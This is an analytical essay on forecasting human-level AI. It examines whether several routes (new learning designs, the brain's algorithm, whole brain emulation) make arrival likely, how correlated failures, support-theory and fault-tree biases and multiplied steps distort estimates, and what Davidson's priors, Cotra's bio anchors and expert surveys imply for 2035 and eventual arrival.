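1. There are several distinct routes to human-level AI.
2. Each route has a fair chance of working.
3. The routes would not all fail together.
4. One success is enough.

The fourth is true by definition, since a single human-level machine anywhere would settle the matter. The other three are open to dispute.

### Which routes count

Vinge's list covers ways that anything might surpass human intelligence, which is a different event from building human-level AI. A group of people with good computers might surpass human intelligence without any machine reaching human level. A workstation in 1993 would have scored nothing on a written intelligence test by itself, but Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any such test.

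He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. If so, much of his confidence came from routes that don't lead to human-level AI, since only the first of his four means clearly leads there.

Chalmers uses a broader definition of AI. He stipulates that a person with brain implants counts as an artificial system, so a sufficiently intelligent person with implants would count as AI of greater than human level. He doesn't extend this to brains improved by wholly biological means. This report defines human-level AI as a machine that does what people do, which excludes people with implants too.

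*Superintelligence* lists five routes, according to the reading group's summary: AI, whole brain emulation, improvements to biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Only the first two would produce a human-level machine, but the others could help indirectly. Bostrom expects that people with better brains would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. Enhancement would then make the first two routes more likely to succeed, without being another route to a human-level machine itself.

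"AI" also covers several routes, and the number depends on how someone divides them. Predictive world models, continual learning and hybrids with symbolic rules could count as three, but dividing a route into three doesn't make it any more likely to work. Most versions of these are also refinements of current designs, so they don't belong in the fallback.

If current designs fail, the serious candidates are a new learning design, the brain's own learning algorithm and a copy of a whole brain. Artificial evolution is a fourth, but the computing power it would take is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom gives the extreme example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent with enough computing power. The amount it needs is physically impossible, so a route like this adds nothing to the probability.

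The second premise, that each route has a fair chance, must be weighed against the record of failed predictions that made Chalmers cautious. He acknowledges that "every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult to date". Many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thinks their failure should change people's beliefs significantly, though he isn't sure how.

Most of those predictions were about dates, however, and a method can miss every deadline its supporters set and still work. Neural networks disappointed several generations of researchers before they became the basis of the leading systems. The record is good evidence that any given route will take longer than its advocates say, but much weaker evidence that it will never succeed.

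### What happens when routes are linked

The third premise matters most to the arithmetic. Suppose there are four routes: current designs, a new learning design, the brain's learning algorithm and whole brain emulation. Suppose also, for illustration, that each has a 40% chance of eventually working, and leave wars and bans aside. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

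1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ = 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

Multiplying the four routes' chances of failure is correct only if learning that one route has failed would not change the estimates for the others. Without that assumption, if each route has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 40% if all four work in exactly the same circumstances, which makes three of them redundant.

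A simple way to model correlation between the four routes is to imagine two equally likely worlds. In the hard world, building intelligence is difficult by any method and each route has a 10% chance of working, while in the easy world each has a 70% chance. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the probability that at least one works is 34% in the hard world and 99% in the easy one. The average is 67%, compared with 87% if the routes were independent.

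The gap widens once a route fails. Failure is three times as likely in the hard world (90% against 30%), so one failure raises the probability of being in that world from 50% to 75%. The three remaining routes then have a 45% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 78% if the routes were independent. After a second failure, the two remaining routes have a 26% chance, compared with 64% under independence. After a third, the last route has a 12% chance instead of 40%.

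How much this matters depends on how different the two worlds are. Every row below gives each route the same 40% chance overall.

| Chance for each route in the hard and easy worlds | At least one of four works | At least one of the other three works, after one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% (independent) | 87% | 78% |
| 25% and 55% | 82% | 70% |
| 10% and 70% | 67% | 45% |
| 0% and 80% | 50% | 17% |

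The last column corresponds to the fallback, which is the probability of success if current designs have already failed. Using the 87% there would count a route that is no longer available. In the earlier example, a person who gave current designs a 40% chance of sufficing had a fallback of 80% for eventual arrival, close to the independent figure. If that person used the third row instead, the fallback would be 45%, their probability that human-level AI ever arrives would fall from 86% to 65%, and the discount would grow from 9 points to 30.

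In the bottom row, adding routes could not raise the first total above 50%, because every route fails in the hard world. More routes increase the chance of success only if some of them could succeed where the others fail.

### Obstacles that routes share

Engineers call this problem common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a review of how people judge risks, gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor's core, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. If each system had a one in a hundred chance of failing, an engineer who assumed the failures were independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion.

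The routes to human-level AI could have a similar weakness. As Vinge pointed out, the first three of his four means all depend on better hardware. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge thought hardware progress might then level off, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements.

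Success on ordinary chips has since made this less plausible, at least for the abstract reasoning that current systems do well. It remains a possible explanation if they stall elsewhere. What the failure of current designs would reveal about the other routes depends on its cause:

| Why current designs fail | A new learning design | The brain's learning algorithm | Copying a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
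| Developers run out of suitable text | Unaffected if it learns from less data | Hardly affected | Unaffected |
| Training produces skills that don't extend to unfamiliar problems | May have the same fault | Hardly affected | Unaffected |
| Human-level thought needs far more computing power than expected | Delayed | Delayed | Probably delayed most |
| Brains use physics that computers can't simulate | Blocked on ordinary computers | Blocked on ordinary computers | Blocked on ordinary computers |

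The first two causes are faults in how today's systems learn. Most critics of current designs have such faults in mind, and brains show that another way of learning avoids them. If one of these faults caused a stall, that would be fairly weak evidence that human-level AI is hard to build. The last two causes would be much stronger evidence, but fewer people expect them.

The routes are more likely to fail together because of ignorance. Nobody knows what current designs lack, how the brain learns or which details of a neuron an emulation must copy. If intelligence depends on a principle that is very hard to discover, researchers might fail both to invent a new learning design and to work out the brain's algorithm. This would be less of a problem for emulation, since researchers could copy the principle without understanding it, but they would still have to know which parts of the brain contain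 it.

The routes also depend on some of the same funding and technology. A long stall in current designs might persuade investors to withdraw from AI altogether, and brain emulation depends on chips and tracing software that the AI industry has made cheaper. But a stall could also help other routes, because researchers who gave up on current designs would be free to try something else.

Emulating the brain and using its learning algorithm are also less independent than they look, since Bostrom expects work on emulation to "spill over" into AI that borrows principles from biology. Both would be harder if neuroscientists learned nothing useful about how neurons store memories.

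However closely the routes are linked, the probability that at least one works can't be lower than the probability that the best one does. Someone who gives whole brain emulation a 70% chance of eventually working even if current designs fail should therefore give human-level AI at least a 70% chance of eventually arriving in that case, setting aside the risk of wars, bans and other defeaters. For estimating whether it will eventually arrive, it makes sense to put more effort into judging the strongest route than into finding a sixth or seventh.

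Having several routes raises the probability of human-level AI even less for a date such as 2035. Whole brain emulation has almost no chance of arriving by then, so the main alternatives are inventing a new learning design and working out the brain's algorithm. Both depend on someone finding a still unknown idea in the next few years, so they are likely to succeed or fail together.

### How a list of routes raises the estimate

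Even a correct formula overstates the chance of success if the estimates for the separate routes are too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns that small overestimates accumulate when someone combines many ways for a thing to happen. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of at least one success. If an optimist gives each route a modest-sounding 15%, the total becomes 80%. The post adds that people rarely do the calculation and just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, which leaves the overestimate hidden.

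Experiments give some reason to expect such overestimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When exactly one of *A* and *B* must be true, the probability that people give to *A* is:

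P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases usually increases its support. Suppose someone assigns a support of 3 to "people will build human-level AI" and 2 to "they won't", which gives human-level AI a 60% chance. Then they read about three routes separately, and these seem to have supports of 2, 1.5 and 1, for a total of 4.5. Their estimate rises to 4.5/6.5, or 69%, although they may have learned nothing new. If they then read an equally detailed list of ways to fail, and the support for failure rises from 2 to 3, their estimate falls back to 60%.

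Doctors make this kind of error in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. On average they gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the estimates add up to 164%.

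When there were only two possibilities, the estimates added up to almost exactly 100%. Among 149 medical students who read the same case, some estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay and the others the chance that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the probability of whatever someone has spelled out for them, and that merely being asked about an outcome doesn't have this effect. They recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

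A forecaster could follow that advice by listing the ways every route might fail as carefully as the routes themselves. The forecaster could also estimate directly the probability that human-level AI will ever arrive, and compare it with the total from the list. This check isn't perfect. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which people's judgements were sometimes above and sometimes below the totals that support theory predicts.

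### What people forget when a list is short

The same psychology can also make the fallback too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with fault trees, which engineers use to diagram the ways a system can fail. They showed students a tree of reasons a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each reason caused. One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the named causes.

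| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29 people) | Second short tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | Not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | Not shown | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | Not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "All other problems" if people had allowed for the missing causes | | 47% | 61% |

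People who saw a short tree should have moved the probability of the missing causes into the last category, "all other problems." They moved only a little of it there and gave most of it to the causes they could see. Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, averaging about 15 years of experience, did almost as badly. The mechanics gave the last category 22%, but the answers of colleagues who saw the full tree implied 44%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

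Someone who thinks about human-level AI only in terms of larger language models groups every other route under "some other way", and will probably give that vague category too little probability. Naming the other routes corrects this, so an estimate that rises after someone reads the list isn't necessarily inflated. The experiments show that the students' answers about cars were inconsistent, but not which group was right.

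The abstract of the original paper, *Fault trees*, reports that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split into two, but that adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects. Counting several versions of deep learning as separate routes could therefore mislead people more than describing each one at length.

A different bias affects how people combine the probabilities. Farnam Street describes a choice between three bets on drawing marbles. The first has a 50% chance of winning. The second pays if seven draws are all red, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles are red. The third pays if at least one of seven draws is red, from a bag in which 10% are red. People most often prefer the second bet, although it has the lowest chance of winning (48%), and like the third least, although it has the highest (52%). People who combine routes by intuition may therefore underestimate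 the chance that at least one succeeds. Calculating the combined probability removes this error but doesn't correct any exaggeration in the separate estimates.

### Multiplying too many steps

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by listing requirements instead of routes. The most detailed estimate of this kind is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in several forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that each of ten steps would be achieved by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

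| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% |
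| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't derail the work | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is an estimate for transformative AGI, not for human-level AI as defined here. Transformative AGI means AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. A machine that matched people at intellectual tasks but cost $10,000 an hour would not qualify. Leaving out the steps for running costs, robots and mass production raises the product to 9%. The two software steps alone give 24%, and the first alone gives 60%.

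These figures are only rough guides, because each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and an AI might need more computing power than anyone has at any price. But most of the pessimism comes from concerns about factories, robots and costs rather than a missing design. Both software figures date from 2023, before models reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is likely, and they give much higher odds for later dates.

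They acknowledge the usual objection to such lists, that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 93% for the combined probability to reach 50%. Their own estimates give the same combined probability as ten steps at about 58% each.

They were trying to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two stages once he had passed the first four, while betting markets put it at about 75%. To match the markets, Silver would have needed roughly 80% for one stage and 90% for the other, which many people who have read about overconfidence would hesitate to write down in advance. The article adds that a motivated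 sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, and quotes Yudkowsky's verdict that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology".

That verdict goes too far, for the reasons Jeff Kaufman gave when he defended his cryonics estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also have a fair answer to the charge that they ignored other routes. Their first step covers any algorithm, and their only technical requirement is that the system run on semiconductor chips. It is harder to judge whether they conditioned properly. They raised their figures for chips and power plants because they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build them much faster. But they also assumed that AGI would make wars and regulation more likely, which lowers the later figures.

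Conditioning each step's probability on earlier successes can matter a lot, as the two-worlds calculation shows. Ten independent steps at 60% each have a 0.6% chance of all succeeding. If each step instead has a 30% chance in a hard world and a 90% chance in an equally likely easy one, the average for any one step is still 60%, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 17%. Success at the first few steps would make the easy world almost certain, so the probability for each later step should be nearly 90%. Such links between outcomes therefore weaken both the argument that many routes make success likely and the argument that many required steps make it unlikely.

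A forecast of human-level AI needs both kinds of calculation because each route contains several steps. Suppose that copying a brain takes four steps, each with an 80% chance of success given the ones before. The route then has a 41% chance, close to the 40% used above. If each step had a 90% chance, the route would have a 66% chance. A forecaster's estimate could easily move between 80% and 90% on a question as uncertain as which chemical details a simulated neuron needs.

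## How long a missing design would delay human-level AI

If current designs fall short, human-level AI by 2035 depends mainly on someone soon having an idea that nobody has had yet. Engineers who know what they are building can estimate when they will finish by listing the remaining tasks and recalling how long similar ones took. Nobody can make such a list for an unknown idea, so researchers might find it within a year or not for a century.

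In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues through imaginary debates with forecasters that the eventual arrival of human-level AI is one of the few predictable facts about the future, because brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep making progress on it. But he thinks people can almost never predict the timing of a new invention more than two years ahead. Some people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would come in 1903 and 1945. In both cases, Yudkowsky writes, some people said two years beforehand that the invention was still 50 years away.

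A delay lowers the probability of human-level AI by 2035 far more than the probability that it is ever built. The second probability falls only by the chance that something stops the work during the delay.

### A forecast that ignores what AI can do

One way to forecast a discovery is to consider only how long people have been looking for it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should now assign to success.

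The simplest method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure. By this rule, someone in 2020 would have given AGI a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

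Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, *p*. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). If *N* stands for 1/*p* + *n*, the chance that all of the next *m* years fail is:

(*N* − 1)/*N* × *N*/(*N* + 1) × … × (*N* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *m* − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *m* − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of success within *m* more years:

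P = *m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300. After 70 years without success, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 3%. The chance by 2100, 74 years from now, is 74/443, or about 17%. The table shows how much these chances depend on *p*.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Within 10 years | Within 74 years |
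|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1/72 | 12% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 3% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1% | 6% |

Seventy years of failure by AI researchers give little support to the common argument that success must be far off. In the table, someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1/300 lowers it only to 1/370 after those seventy years, because they never expected quick success. The failures greatly lower the estimate only for people who first expected success soon. As Davidson points out, a very low forecast has to come mostly from believing at the outset that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

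He considers his reasons for choosing 1/300 fairly weak. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance that a serious field achieves a central aim within a century, which implies a *p* of about 1/300. He also considered famous mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, but he doubted that solving one resembles building AGI. He thinks values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 are reasonable.

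The method deliberately leaves out how close researchers are to human-level AI and how fast they are approaching it. The isolated person would give the same 3% whether the AI of 2026 could barely play draughts or could prove famous theorems. As an overall forecast, 3% is therefore far too low for anyone who thinks current designs might suffice. It is more useful as a starting point for the fallback, the probability of human-level AI if they don't. In that case progress with current designs has stopped short of the goal, so it is weaker evidence of how near the goal is. But the isolated person still overlooks that researchers would start the new search with far better tools than they had in 1956.

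Counting effort instead of years raises the estimated probability of human-level AI by 2036. In one version, Davidson treated each 1% increase in the total work ever done by AI researchers as one trial. That gives about ten trials a year if the total grows by 11% a year, roughly the recent growth in AI papers, and about four if it grows by 4.3%, the rate he took as typical of research. His central estimate, as of 2020, rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run, it rose to 15%.

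He averaged these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would drop to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, which it did.

This report's running example uses a fallback of 15% by 2035, which is well above most of these figures. Anyone who holds it must believe that the next nine years of searching will be several times as productive as an average nine years since 1956. That is plausible, given the number of researchers, the supply of chips and AI's growing role in running experiments. But much of that effort depends on current designs continuing to attract investment. If those designs stalled and investors withdrew, researchers would run fewer trials just when the search for a new design became urgent.

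### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

Another approach is to assume that the design will be available once computers are powerful enough, and to estimate when that will be. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She forecast when companies could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

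Cotra didn't know how much computation that would take, so she used several estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. For each anchor, the table gives the total arithmetic operations for training and the weight she put on it, as summarised by Epoch AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes between birth and age 32 | about 10²⁸ | 5% |
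| Training a neural network that computes about as fast as a brain (three versions) | about 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| The same speed, with as many adjustable weights as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³ | 10% |
| What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The neural-network estimates differ widely because nobody knew how much experience a model would need to process before training could determine whether a change to it had helped. Training takes relatively little compute if a task gives feedback within seconds, but each round of feedback takes vastly more if the model must first work for months.

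Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and companies more willing to spend. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Yudkowsky objected that having enough computing power doesn't tell people how to design a human-level AI. He wrote that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. In Yudkowsky's view, the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same mistake in 1988, when he predicted that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010 because supercomputers would by then match his estimate of the brain's speed, 10 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky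 compares Moravec's reasoning to expecting human-level AI as soon as people can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

This is a strong objection to any precise date, but Yudkowsky still thought Cotra's forecast was probably too late, because he expected that within three decades researchers would find a method that needed less computation. Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model understated the probability of human-level AI by distant dates, because by then the field would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

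Sceptics usually complained that her forecast was too early because today's methods would never be enough. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of her report, Karnofsky replies that a need for breakthroughs would make the forecast too early only if AI researchers could not achieve them in the coming decades. He adds that if money, talent and computing power are plentiful and one weakness is holding up progress, many people will work on it. His reply is fairly persuasive for forecasts of 2050 or 2060, but much less so for forecasts of 2035, because nine years may not be enough even for a determined effort.

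Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what has happened since. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, an estimate based mainly on one study of image recognition, but it improved by about 200% a year. Including growth in computing power, the effective compute available for training rose 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

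That error makes a large difference over a decade. The language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. With 3.6-fold growth a year, it would take 20 years, until 2040, to reach 3 × 10³⁴ operations, which is around the middle of the neural-network estimates. With 10.7-fold growth, it would take 11 years, until 2031. In 2023, Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. Another analyst, John Crox, later put the corrected growth rates into that version and got 2030.

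The correction makes an early date more likely if current designs suffice. It doesn't directly affect estimates of how long a missing design would take to find, because the model assumes that nothing essential is missing. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the gains from better algorithms largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, so the steady pace of those gains doesn't show when a breakthrough will come.

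### How often AI has changed its methods

Past changes of method are a more direct guide to how often large ideas arrive. From 1956 and for decades afterwards, AI researchers mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust every weight in a multilayer network. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning soon displaced older methods. The transformer followed in 2017, and in 2024 companies released models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

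Deciding which of these counts as a change of method takes judgement, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice. The last column below assumes that changes come at random at a constant average rate, so the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − *e*^(−10/*I*), where *I* is the average interval between changes, in years.

| Changes counted | Intervals in years | Average | Chance of another within 10 years |
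|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 and 2012 | 56 | 56 | 16% |
| 1956, 1986 and 2012 | 30, 26 | 28 | 30% |
| All five | 30, 26, 5, 7 | 17 | 44% |
| 2012, 2017 and 2024 | 5, 7 | 6 | 81% |

The transformer and the reasoning models are both forms of deep learning, so they are doubtful examples of the kind of new idea that critics think is missing. Leaving them out gives an average of 28 years between changes, but from only two intervals. If changes come at random, the 95% confidence range for the true average is about 10 years to about 230.

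A new method also might not be good enough to reach human level. If each one has a one in four chance of being good enough, the 30% falls to about 9%. But far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s or the 1990s, so an average over the field's whole history probably understates the current rate of new methods.

A new design would also take time to get working after someone thought of it. Twenty-six years passed between the popularisation of backpropagation and AlexNet's victory, largely because computers were too slow and datasets too small. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind deep learning's success were decades old and became competitive only with more computing power. Lack of computing power is a much smaller obstacle now. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and a future design could start with far more chips than the transformer did.

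If a missing idea takes even five years to develop, human-level AI by 2035 becomes much less likely. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding the idea. Over nine years, they would have a 37% chance of finding it. But if it then needs five years of development, they have to find it by 2030, and the chance falls to 19%. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that current methods might reach their limits only at the end of the decade. If most researchers waited until then to look elsewhere, they would start searching at about the time they needed to have found the idea.

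### Dates from sceptics and forecasters

Some critics of current designs, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun, have given dates of their own. These appear below with dates from Cotra's report, the survey by Grace and colleagues, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in which Patel talks with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

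| Source | Year of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | 2018 | Human-level AI | Centuries away |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2052 |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 |

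Brooks and LeCun both think that current methods lack something essential, but their estimates of the time to human-level AI differ by a factor of ten or more. Doubting current designs therefore does very little to narrow the date, which depends mostly on how hard the missing part is to find. LeCun thinks he already knows roughly what to build, so he sees the remaining work as closer to engineering, which people can schedule. His date depends on that proposal working. If it failed, he would have to wait for an idea that is still unknown.

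The 76% of AAAI's respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough gave no date for human-level AI. Grace and colleagues did ask for dates, but according to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task came 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. The forecast for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Because these forecasts changed so much in a year, their exact dates deserve little weight.

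Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still called it the most recent large survey of experts. By then, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s. Estimates from the different methods have all moved in the same direction, but they reflect the same news about the same systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those systems stalled, most of the forecasts would probably move back together.

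The specialists who follow current systems most closely have kept moving their forecasts earlier. AI Futures reported slightly earlier dates in its second-quarter 2026 update. By November, Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, through a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. Erdil put the probability at about 20%, mainly because he doubted whether better AI systems could keep making large advances with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data.

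Kokotajlo gives an early date for human-level AI even though he accepts that current designs learn inefficiently from data. He expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated the research, so in effect he thinks a missing design would cause only a short delay. Someone who agrees with him about the faults but not about automated research should give much later dates if current designs fall short. Tests of AI at AI research suggest caution about relying on automated research to find a missing design, since agents have so far been much better at running experiments than at inventing methods.

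None of these forecasts shows when human-level AI would arrive if current designs stalled, because they all allow for the possibility that current designs succeed. To estimate that date, a survey would have to ask respondents to assume that current designs had stalled.

### What can go wrong during a long wait

A delay also lowers the probability that human-level AI is ever built, because it leaves more time for something to prevent it permanently, such as human extinction or a ban that is never lifted. If the chance of such an event is 0.2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. A century's delay would therefore remove about 18% of whatever probability remained.

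The 0.2% is only illustrative. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or about 0.04% a year, but war, disease or politics could also permanently prevent human-level AI.

Discovery and disaster are in a race. If each has a constant chance every year, the probability that discovery comes first depends only on the average wait, *W*, and the yearly chance of a defeater, *d*:

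P = 1 / (1 + *d* × *W*)

| Average wait for the design | Eventual probability if *d* is 0.2% | Eventual probability if *d* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 91% |
| 50 years | 91% | 67% |
| 100 years | 83% | 50% |
| 370 years | 57% | 21% |

With a yearly risk of 0.2%, a delay of a few decades lowers the eventual probability only slightly, but a delay of several centuries lowers it a lot. The last row uses Davidson's current yearly chance of 1/370, held constant. In his model, the yearly chance keeps falling as failures accumulate, which lowers the 57% to about 46%. So someone who expects human-level AI to arrive very late should be somewhat less confident that it will ever arrive, unless they think permanent defeaters are extremely unlikely.

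Most people are unsure how hard the missing idea is to find, and that uncertainty can explain a low probability of human-level AI by 2035 alongside a high eventual one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that no design could ever work. Otherwise, the average wait is equally likely to be 30 years or 200 years, and each year there is a 0.2% risk of an event that permanently prevents human-level AI. The probability of human-level AI is then about 14% by 2035 and about 79% eventually, close to the fallback probabilities of 15% and 80% in the earlier example. If neither human-level AI nor such an event had occurred by 2060, the probability that the average wait is 30 years would have fallen from almost half to about a quarter.

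Brain emulation could limit the longest waits. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and he allows for a further delay of 20 to 50 years. Anyone who finds that range credible should give little weight to an average wait of 370 years, even if they think people may never discover a new learning design.

Many defeaters would also be temporary. A ban might last 20 years, and a financial crash might close AI laboratories for a decade. Such interruptions could prevent human-level AI from arriving by 2035 while barely changing the chance that it ever arrives. They affect that eventual chance mainly by giving a permanent obstacle more time to arise.
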